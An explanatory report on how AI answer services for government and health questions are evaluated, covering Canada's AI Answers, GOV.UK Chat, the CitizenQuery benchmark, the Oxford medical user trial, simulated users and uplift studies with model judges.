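The number of answers behind the first accuracy figure is unclear. The office reports 800 reviewed questions in one place and a share of 13%, or about 230, in another. The smaller number fits the overall 30% better. With 230 answers, the 94% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the whole rise to 96.7% could be due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if there were 800 answers.

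In the third trial, software scored 174 of the 1,155 reviewed answers. This can't have changed the measured accuracy much, because the whole sample had only about 38 errors. Even if all 38 were among the answers that people reviewed, those answers would be 96.1% accurate.

The office calls an answer golden if it is fully correct and useful. In the first trial, 28% of the reviewed answers were accurate but not golden, compared with only 14.5% in the second. Accuracy rose by just one point between the two trials, so it doesn't reflect most of the apparent improvement. The rise in golden answers is too large to be chance, whichever number of reviews is right for the first trial. The golden share is probably more informative than accuracy for a user with a decision to make. "You have 30 days" would count as accurate for the claimant in the appeal scenario, but a strict reviewer wouldn't call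 it golden. The office gives no golden share for the third trial.

### Why the trend has no clear cause

Accuracy rose while positive feedback fell from 88% to 65%. The trials can't establish whether users don't value accuracy or whether the service became more correct and less helpful, because each trial drew different people with different questions. The first recruited from a sign-in page and the second from a range of general pages. Most of the pages in the third belonged to four departments and covered subjects such as employment insurance, public service pay, Indian status, flu and measles.

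An easier mix of questions can raise accuracy even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose a system correctly answers 98% of simple questions and 88% of difficult ones. If 60% of the questions are simple, its accuracy is 94%. If 87% are simple, its accuracy is 96.7%. The Canada.ca Experience Office believes that the topics in its third trial were more complex, so the figures may understate how much the system improved.

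The fall in positive feedback also has several possible explanations. Harder topics could account for it, as the office suggests. People choose whether to leave feedback, and those who came to sign in may differ from those who came about a lost job. A correct reply can also disappoint, for instance by telling someone that they don't qualify for a benefit. *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), FWD50's description of a conference session, puts positive feedback at 76% across four trials, an overall average that hides the fall.

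User feedback is a poor check on accuracy, because users who could recognise a wrong answer would often not have needed to ask. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users of a similar British service thought its answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from the government's website. Others believed they would spot any mistakes.

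To find out whether AI Answers improved, the office could use a sample of live questions from the first trial as a fixed test suite and put them to the latest version. Experts would grade the old and new replies without knowing which was which, leaving out questions whose right answer had changed since the trial.

### Faults that accuracy can miss

In the third trial, the reviewers' most common complaint was that links led to a general topic page instead of the specific page the user needed. AI Answers relies heavily on its links, as its product manager, Gil Côté, explained in the Canada School of Public Service's recorded talk *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026). The service aims for no more than four sentences and gives a single link, because several links could leave users unsure which to trust. If that link leads to a general page, the user still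 has to do the searching that the service should have spared them, even if every sentence in the answer is accurate.

A task-based suite could test for this fault if the expected outcome included the page where the user can take the next step. For the appeal scenario, that would be the appeal form page. The test writer could make it compulsory, since a claimant with one day left may not otherwise find the form in time.

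The review also revealed faults in the websites. Employment and Social Development Canada found outdated information about how to submit forms, and the Treasury Board Secretariat found instructions that weren't in plain language. Because AI Answers uses only government pages, it can repeat an outdated instruction. A person or model grading the reply against the page would pass it. A reviewer needs to know the current procedure to see that both the page and the reply are wrong.

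### Six criteria and 90% accuracy

Britain's GOV.UK Chat opened to all users of the government's mobile app in May 2026. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes it as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging it. The table uses invented replies to the appeal scenario to show what faults each criterion could catch.

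| Criterion | Requirement | A reply that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Follows the GOV.UK pages the system retrieved | Takes the time limit from the model's memory |
| Relevance and answer rate | Addresses the question and handles out-of-scope ones properly | Explains what an appeal is |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | "File by 13 April" |
| Factual completeness | Includes all necessary details | Doesn't mention that the evidence can follow |
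| Reliability | Gives consistent answers | Says 2 April on one attempt and 13 April on the next |
| Reputational safety | Avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | Insults the benefits office |

A reply could meet all six criteria and still leave the claimant to work out part of the answer. "You have 30 days from the date on the letter, and you can send evidence later" is grounded, relevant, accurate and arguably complete, but the claimant has to work out that the deadline is tomorrow. The chatbot also doesn't give advice, so someone who asked "Should I wait for my evidence?" might get a pointer to the guidance instead of an answer. And because two of the criteria compare the reply with GOV.UK, neither would reveal an outdated page like the Canadian one.

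Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reports that the team's accuracy score rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, which the team credits to its data scientists and better underlying models. Experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, a stricter definition than the everyday one. Answers that fail usually address only part of the question. In Canada, some partial answers may have counted as accurate but not golden, so the British 90% could be closer in meaning to the Canadian 80.5% than to the 95%. The headline figures therefore don't show that the Canadian service is better.

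The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Whether that is worse than answering every question depends on what the other users do next. They may phone the department if they get no answer, but they have no reason to if they get a wrong one.

Participants in the pilots said that the answers helped them decide what to do next, and mentioned clear wording, relevant links and step-by-step lists. Some said the answers saved them a phone call. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages probably come from the 45 survey responses in the app study, since 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those figures. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% is about 58% to 85%.

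The web pilot also included 99 usability tests, each with five timed tasks, much like the tests in which clinicians tried out health records. The March report doesn't give the share of tasks that participants completed correctly. That share would have been better evidence about their decisions than whether they felt helped.

### What outsiders found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good reply, a wrong one and a misleading one.

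The good reply went to someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest and wanted to know whether to file a tax return. The chatbot gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, said other circumstances might still require a return, and explained how else the tax authority collects tax on interest.

In the wrong reply, the chatbot said that a person giving a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. But British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on a gain despite receiving no money. Someone who relied on this reply might give the house away and learn about the bill afterwards.

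The third user had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to return their winter fuel payment. "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment," the chatbot replied. It suggested checking whether their income exceeded the threshold, £35,000 of total taxable income, only further down. The reply is wrong if the user has more than £2,000 of other taxable income, and the user didn't say whether they did. A better reply would put the condition first: "You can keep it if your total taxable income is no more than £35,000." It would contain nearly the same information, but a user who read only the first sentence would know what to check.

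A checklist could easily miss this fault, because the reply does mention the threshold. A compulsory point would have to specify that the condition comes before or with the "no". Tax specialists raised the same problem at a meeting with HMRC, whose *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026) record a promise to investigate why the chatbot gives a definitive answer before the context.

LITRG found accuracy below 90% but gives no figure, and it notes that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings can be true. If a tenth of all questions were about tax and the chatbot got only 60% of those right, it would need about 93% on everything else to average 90%. The overall figure would then badly mislead a user with a tax question. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot doesn't draw on the tax authority's manuals, so it may lack the material to answer some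 tax questions.

The consumer organisation Which? tested the chatbot with questions its readers often ask. The chatbot repeatedly refused to say how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, even after Which? reworded the question. The refusals may be correct under the service's own rules, because the question counts as a request for advice. If so, they wouldn't lower the 88% answer rate, which covers only questions in scope.

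On rental income, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It didn't mention that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, or that new digital reporting rules had applied since April to landlords earning more than £50,000. It explained those rules in detail when the tester asked about them directly, but a landlord who had never heard of them wouldn't know to ask. In live review, a reviewer can miss this kind of gap if they mark only the answer to the user's question.

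### General chatbots on government questions

Many people put such questions to ordinary chatbots instead. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, and partners in the United States built a large fixed test of how chatbots answer them (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). A language model read 2,781 GOV.UK pages and wrote 22,066 questions with expected answers. It imitated the style of real requests for advice on Reddit and gave each question a fictional asker with an age, income and region. The test is still a question-answer benchmark because it has no decision with an expected outcome.

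The team tested 11 models. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score is a form of F1, the measure that penalises both omissions and unsupported additions. These are the results for four of the models, all since overtaken, without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the expected answer |
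|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean, so its typical answer was better but its bad answers were worse or more frequent. For people making decisions about benefits or immigration, the bad answers matter more. The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT models answered only 500 questions and most of the others answered 7,355. No model declined more than 1.4% of the questions.

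The scores are probably too generous. An expected answer averages about 80 words (500 characters), and Claude's replies made nearly 17 more claims than the expected answer. If each fact in the expected answer could support only one claim, a score of 0.87 would require more than 50 separate facts in those 80 words. The judge must therefore have accepted several claims for each fact, or accepted claims that the expected answer didn't support. However, Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgments and found only minor differences.

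The mistakes are more useful to a scenario writer than the averages. According to the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong answer that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send someone to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where the grant isn't available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without first getting its legal form, which determines the return it has to file and when. Each mistake could become a scenario, with a second version in which the same advice would be right.

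### When the right answer expires

Majithia and colleagues expect their answer key to go out of date almost immediately because GOV.UK changes constantly. They plan to update it regularly, replacing only the affected items.

*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's Department for Business and Trade about a Google summary that gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. A test suite with the old fees in its answer key would mark answers that give the current ones wrong.

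An outdated answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten of 100 scenarios depend on a rule that has just changed. One system follows the new rule and gets nine of the ten right. Another follows the old rule and gets all ten wrong, though nine of its answers would have been right before the change. Each gets 81 of the other 90 right. The current system's true score is 90% and the outdated system's is 81%, but scoring with the old key swaps them.

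Besides a record of the rule's version, each scenario therefore needs a named person who watches for changes and then updates the expected outcome or retires the scenario. After a change, the evaluator can compare new scores with earlier ones only on the scenarios that stayed the same, unless they run the older system again.

Evaluators could instead fix the scenario's date by telling the system that today is 1 April 2025. This may work for a model that answers from memory, but AI Answers downloads current web pages for each question, so it would also need archived copies of the pages from that date.

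Asking the same questions repeatedly can show when a system's answers go out of date, and can reveal errors that a single run might miss. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that some answers were out of date because the chatbots had missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several chatbots also stated a rule from one of the UK's four nations without mentioning that the others have different rules.

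Live questions can replace retired scenarios. Canada.ca's *Iterative design for AI help applications* recommends building test sets from the comments visitors leave on government pages, which number up to 4,000 every weekday. Teams must first remove every comment in which software has redacted personal information. This protects privacy, but it may also remove some of the questions that describe people's circumstances most fully, which make the best scenarios.

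### When the system has seen the approved answers

Expert review produces approved answers that a service can also give to its system as context, as AI Answers does. In the recorded talk, Ryan Hyma, a technical adviser, said the system's context includes earlier questions and answers as well as golden answers that experts have validated. Reusing these answers may well help users, since many of them ask the same things, but it means the answers can no longer serve as an independent test of the system.

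Suppose a suite has 100 scenarios and the system has access to the approved answers for 40 of them. It gets all 40 right, along with 48 of the other 60. It scores 88% overall but only 80% on the scenarios whose answers it didn't have.

Côté said in the same talk that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of common questions, compared with over 90% for AI Answers. He didn't say which version of ChatGPT was tested, when the test took place, or whether AI Answers had been given approved answers to those questions. If it had, the comparison would partly measure access to those answers. This is less of a problem for the trial results because members of the public wrote the questions, but common questions recur, and some will have matched an approved answer.

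The simplest protection is to keep some reviewed questions out of the system permanently and use only those for testing. It is safer to split the questions by the rule or procedure they depend on than at random. Two people may have asked the same thing in different words, and a random split could put one version in the system and the other in the test set. The British team has a related policy for GOV.UK Chat. It doesn't make fixes aimed at specific queries, because an improvement has to work across all the published guidance.

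Automatic scoring can make the problem worse. Suppose software passes a new answer if it resembles one that experts approved, and the system used that approved answer to write the new one. The two will usually match, even if the approved answer is no longer right. An approved answer that gives last year's company fee would then reach the public and still pass the test.

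## Whether people decide better when the answer passes the test

An up-to-date reply graded by independent experts may still not help the person who asked. A system that passes a task-based suite can reach the expected outcome when given the whole scenario. An expert who finds its reply sufficient is predicting that a user would decide well after reading it. Only a trial with users can test whether people do decide well, and whether they decide better than they would have without the system.

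In the appeal scenario, a system given the date on the letter replies "File by 2 April. The evidence can follow," and a benefits officer marks the reply as a pass. The system deserves the pass, but real claimants might still appeal too late. One might type only "my claim was refused, how long have I got?" and receive the general rule. Another might get the good reply but wait because a friend says an appeal without evidence is hopeless.

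### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a trial that tested models alone and people using them on the same scenarios. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the best level of care for each, choosing from self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the team merged their lists. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

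The team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

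| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

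GPT-4o alone scored 16 percentage points higher than Llama 3 alone on the level of care, but this advantage disappeared among users. Each chatbot group scored within about two points of the control group, based on the published test statistics, so anyone who picked GPT-4o for its higher score would have gained little or nothing. A small effect is still possible, because with 600 answers per group the margin of error on a difference is between five and six points either way.

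The gap on conditions is probably smaller than it looks. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' merged list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more, giving it more chances to be right. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups filled in the same form.

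The models on their own were wrong about the level of care in 44% of cases, so many of their replies would have failed a task-based suite too. Doctors didn't judge whether the replies in the conversations were good enough to act on, so we can't tell from the trial how often people decided badly after a reply that an expert would have passed.

### Where the right answers got lost

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. The drop from the models' 94.9% to the users' result of under 34.5% therefore includes about 26 points lost before a relevant condition was mentioned and at least 34 points lost afterwards.

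Much of the earlier loss came from facts that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message had only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user supplied more later. One participant playing a patient with gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, also found that users may omit context without meaning to and get misleading replies as a result.

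The models also made mistakes. One gave a user part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. GPT-4o told one user to seek emergency care and another to lie down in a dark room, though both had described the haemorrhage in similar words. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only one user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed, so the missing fact may have contributed to the different advice.

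The later loss happened when users had to choose. Conversations mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so users did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Even if every correct condition in the final answers came from the chatbot, only about half the people who had seen one included it in their answer.

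A suite can test for both problems. Scripted conversations, like the one proposed for the diabetic patient, would show whether a system handles missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking, among other things, whether the model asks the key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. The problem of choosing requires a stricter pass mark, because a checklist that gives credit when the right condition appears anywhere in the reply would pass a list of three possibilities that leaves the patient unsure which one applies.

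Newer models may miss fewer facts, since they often asked patients questions in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test. But asking questions wouldn't help a user choose between several suggestions. Bean and colleagues also think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with people.

The participants weren't ill and had nothing at stake beyond a fee of £2.25. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. A person in pain may describe it badly, but they can press on their stomach when the chatbot asks where it hurts. A participant had only the script. Real patients might also check the advice more carefully, or be too frightened to check it. Most of the illnesses were familiar, which probably helped the control group, because people can look up a common complaint without a chatbot.

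### Exam questions and simulated patients

The Oxford team also checked whether exam questions would have predicted the users' results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how users did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions on a condition right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

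Some of that mismatch is noise, because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and one answer changes that score by 17 points. The analysis also compares scenarios with each other, whereas someone choosing a system wants to know whether the model with the higher exam score helps its users more. Three models are too few to answer that question.

For the other substitute, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario and instructions to use lay language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results.

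Simulated users' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated users of GPT-4o scored ten points higher on the level of care, human users scored about three points higher (a coefficient of 0.33 ± 0.25). The coefficients for Llama 3 and Command R+ were 0.31 and 0.20, with margins at least as large as the coefficients. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. Simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs gave the right level of care or all ten gave a wrong one, whereas people given the same scenario varied.

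*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. The simulated users were too cooperative, were rarely ambiguous or frustrated, and made the agents look more successful than they were with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

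Simulated users can also underestimate how often agents succeed with people. In *CUEing User Simulators* (October 2026), agents succeeded with people in 61% of tasks from a later version of the same benchmark, but in 7% to 40% when the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the user, depending on the simulation method. When one person had succeeded at a task and another had failed, simulated versions of the two got different results in at most 31% of such pairs. Since the error varies in both size and direction, an evaluator can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

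Simulated users remain useful for finding faults cheaply, but a high score with them supports only a narrow claim. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.1% accuracy in following doctors' flowcharts across 37,200 simulated cases, but a patient who misunderstands a question could still end up in the wrong place.

### Trials that found a benefit

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight in. The chatbot, built on an older OpenAI mini model, interviewed them for about three and a half minutes and sent the doctor a report. Consultations took 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without it, and patients rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5,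 compared with 3.44.

That is a practical benefit in a crowded clinic, but part of it may come from giving the doctor any history at all, since the control group's reports contained only age and sex. There was also no sign that decisions changed. A classifier could barely distinguish the doctors' notes in one group from those in the other, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. The patients had already decided to see a specialist before they used the chatbot.

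A related trial suggests that training users could remedy missing facts. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 2,113 residents of 11 Chinese provinces a health chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. Half first had short lessons, with videos of 30 seconds or less, on matters such as how to start a conversation with it. Assessors who didn't know who had been trained then scored how well each person's messages showed awareness of their own health needs. The trained group averaged 2.95 and the other group 2.34. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people.

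Everyone in that trial used the chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped, and people can be aware of their needs without making a good decision. The trial also provides another check on simulated users, because Li and colleagues had first tried the lessons on virtual patients. The virtual patients improved by 1.25 points, about twice the real patients' 0.61, so the simulation was right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size.

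The evidence of better decisions is stronger for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, published this year, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. But doctors with AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled trials in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026) and reached a similar conclusion, though they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Access to GPT-5.4 also improved the NOHARM physicians' plans, but they still did worse than the leading models.

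The same thing happens outside medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, all on AI systems from 2024 or earlier. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Compared with the stronger of the two working alone, the combination did 0.54 worse when the AI was stronger and 0.46 better when the person was stronger.

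It's therefore normal that the Oxford participants did worse than the models alone, but unusual that they did no better than people without a chatbot. One likely reason is that the control group had the internet, which is harder to beat than unaided judgment. Doctors also know which facts to give a model and can often tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and the Oxford participants found both hard.

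A much larger trial of laypeople finished collecting data in July 2025. According to the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2025), researchers in Wuhan enrolled 6,360 people to read one of 48 medical vignettes, guess the diagnosis and level of care, and then revise their guess with either DeepSeek or a search engine. The entry gives no results. The design is better than Oxford's because it uses nearly five times as many scenarios and records what each person would have decided without help. However, it could favour DeepSeek by excluding more of the hasty chatbot users. The researchers exclude chatbot users who finish in under six minutes, but search users only if they finish in under three.

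### Advice on people's own problems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 UK adults talked to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a real problem of their own with health, work or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. The figure was above 60% even when the stakes were high.

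A second model screened every message, and the researchers judged only 0.09% of messages potentially harmful after reading the ones it flagged. People acted on the advice, but their well-being at follow-up was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

The advice may still have been good. Mood over three weeks is a rough measure of whether someone was right to apply for a job, and nobody had set an expected outcome for each person's problem. The share of people who followed the advice is also uncertain, because it is self-reported. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only discussed their hobbies.

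Observed choices can differ from reported ones. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how people split the money. This suggests that liking a system's advice is a poor sign of whether the advice had any effect. The experiment can't show whether anyone decided well, because there is no right way to split a prize.

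### When the reply is wrong

Most user trials use whatever answers the model gives, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used replies with planted mistakes. In this experiment, also from November, 180 people made everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Each person got three replies that language models had written in advance, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions drafted by GPT-5.

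In the smart lock scenario, the lock had to be in place within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves. A faulty reply could match that preference and still miss the deadline. People who answered such questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the reply and accepted more replies unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault when it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

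Of the 180 participants, 143 had said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. In a pilot with 21 other people, only six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a factual error that contradicted the linked source. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions or the tailored replies that followed made people less careful, because the two always came together.

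Professionals can be misled in the same way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram. AI advice may also stop people from admitting that they need help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

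These results seem to conflict with the Oxford trial, where users ignored many correct suggestions. The difference may be that Zheng's participants received one finished recommendation they could accept, while the Oxford participants usually received several possible conditions, mostly wrong according to the doctors' lists, and had to choose among them. If so, a clear recommendation gets more people to act on advice, whether it is good or bad.

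### From a suite score to a decision

The share of people who decide well with a system depends on three quantities:

share who decide well = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here c is the share of real conversations in which the user gets the right advice, a is the share of users who decide well after right advice, and b is the share who decide well after wrong advice or none. A suite score estimates c well only if real users give the system the same facts as the scenarios do.

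As an invented example, suppose 80% of users get good advice (c), 70% of those users decide well (a), and 30% of the others do (b). Then 62% of all users decide well (0.56 + 0.06). If 55% would have done so with a search engine, the system helps 7 people in 100. Raising c to 90% brings the total to 66%. The ten-point gain on the suite adds only four points in good decisions because replacing bad advice with good improves a person's chance of deciding well by a − b, or 40 percentage points. If people decided equally well after good and bad advice, a higher score would not help anyone.

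Clarifying questions affect all three quantities. They should raise c, because the system gets the missing facts. If they also make people less careful, b falls. Suppose c rises to 90% but b drops from 30% to 10%. The total is then 64%, and half the gain from better advice is lost. But people who check less also second-guess good advice less. If a also rises from 70% to 80%, the total is 73%. In Zheng's experiment, people accepted both good and bad replies more often, so whether questions help overall depends on how often the system is right afterwards.

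How much a system helps users depends as much on how many would have decided well without it as on how many do with it. A test suite doesn't measure the first number, which changes as search engines and people's habits change. A system's score can therefore improve every year while its benefit to users shrinks.

### A cheaper stand-in for user studies

The most direct way to measure that benefit is a human uplift study, as Pencharz and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call it. One group gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task, sometimes for weeks. The Oxford trial is a short version of this. Because such studies are slow and expensive, the institute developed long-form tasks as a substitute. In these, the model writes a complete plan for someone else to carry out, and a model judge estimates whether the plan would work.

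The judge scores each plan from 0 to 10, and each level adds to the requirements of the level below. The judge works upwards, stops at the first requirement the plan fails to meet, and gives the last level the plan fully met. A plan that scores 5 or more counts as feasible, while one that scores lower lacks something essential.

A cumulative scale reverses the ranking of the two replies from the earlier appeal checklist, where the long guide scored 78% on the weighted average and the short reply 48%. Suppose level 3 requires the date of 2 April, level 5 adds that the evidence can follow, and level 7 adds how to submit the appeal. The short reply reaches level 5 and passes. The long guide stops at level 3 because it never mentions that the evidence can come later, so its good explanation of how to submit adds nothing to its score.

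Stopping early discards information, because a plan with one gap gets the same score as a plan with that gap and ten other faults. The institute therefore also gives partial credit of one to four points for each requirement, regardless of order. The first score indicates whether the plan would work, and the second indicates how complete it is.

The judge grades every plan ten times, and the institute reports the median. This reduces the effect of an occasional odd grade but doesn't correct for leniency shared by all ten gradings, and the judge turned out to be lenient. On one task, it rated 86% of plans by o1-preview, a model from late 2024, as feasible. Two experts then checked a small sample of passing plans from several models and downgraded more than 70% of them. Many plans had described a component in general terms where the rubric required its exact name. The judge accepted these descriptions,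 but the experts applied the rubric strictly.

It is unclear how many of those passes were wrong. A plan that drops from 8 to 6 still counts as feasible, and the missing name may not matter to someone carrying out the plan. Pencharz and colleagues suggest first deciding whether it does, then either deleting the requirement or stating that a general description fails. The check covered only plans that the judge had passed, so to correct the judge's pass rate, the institute would need experts to grade a sample of the failures too.

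To imitate a conversation, the institute sometimes sends the model fixed follow-up requests for more detail, or has a second copy of the model criticise the plan before the final version. Both methods give the model another chance to improve its text, but they don't imitate a user who misreads a step or forgets to mention that they lack a piece of equipment.

### What would justify the stand-in

Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether long-form tasks predict how much a model helps in practice, particularly where people learn by trial and error. Running both kinds of test on the same tasks with the same models would show whether models with higher scores bring larger gains over the internet-only group. Comparing scores with the assisted group's results alone isn't enough, because an easy task would give high figures for both even if the model added nothing.

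Three models, the number in the Oxford trial, are too few to establish such a relationship. The sample should include several models that are close in quality, because almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one. The evaluators should finalize the rubric and write down their predictions before the user study begins. If they adjust the rubric until it fits the studies they already have, that fit is weak evidence that the rubric will predict results for the next model.

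A stand-in score that predicts well for one group of users may fail for another. Doctors and laypeople would benefit differently from the same reply, so a study with experienced scientists wouldn't justify using the score to predict what beginners can do. The score can also become less predictive as models change. If a new model starts asking questions before it answers, users may supply more facts and check less, and the score for a written plan would reflect neither change. An evaluator who relies on a stand-in therefore has to repeat the user study from time to time.

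For short decisions, a stand-in for a trial with participants may not save enough to justify the uncertainty. The Oxford trial's data collection took eight weeks, and its 1,298 participants received about £2,900 in total, before platform fees and staff time, whereas experts spent over 4,000 hours grading EuroExec. A stand-in is much easier to justify when the task takes participants weeks, as it does in some of the institute's studies.
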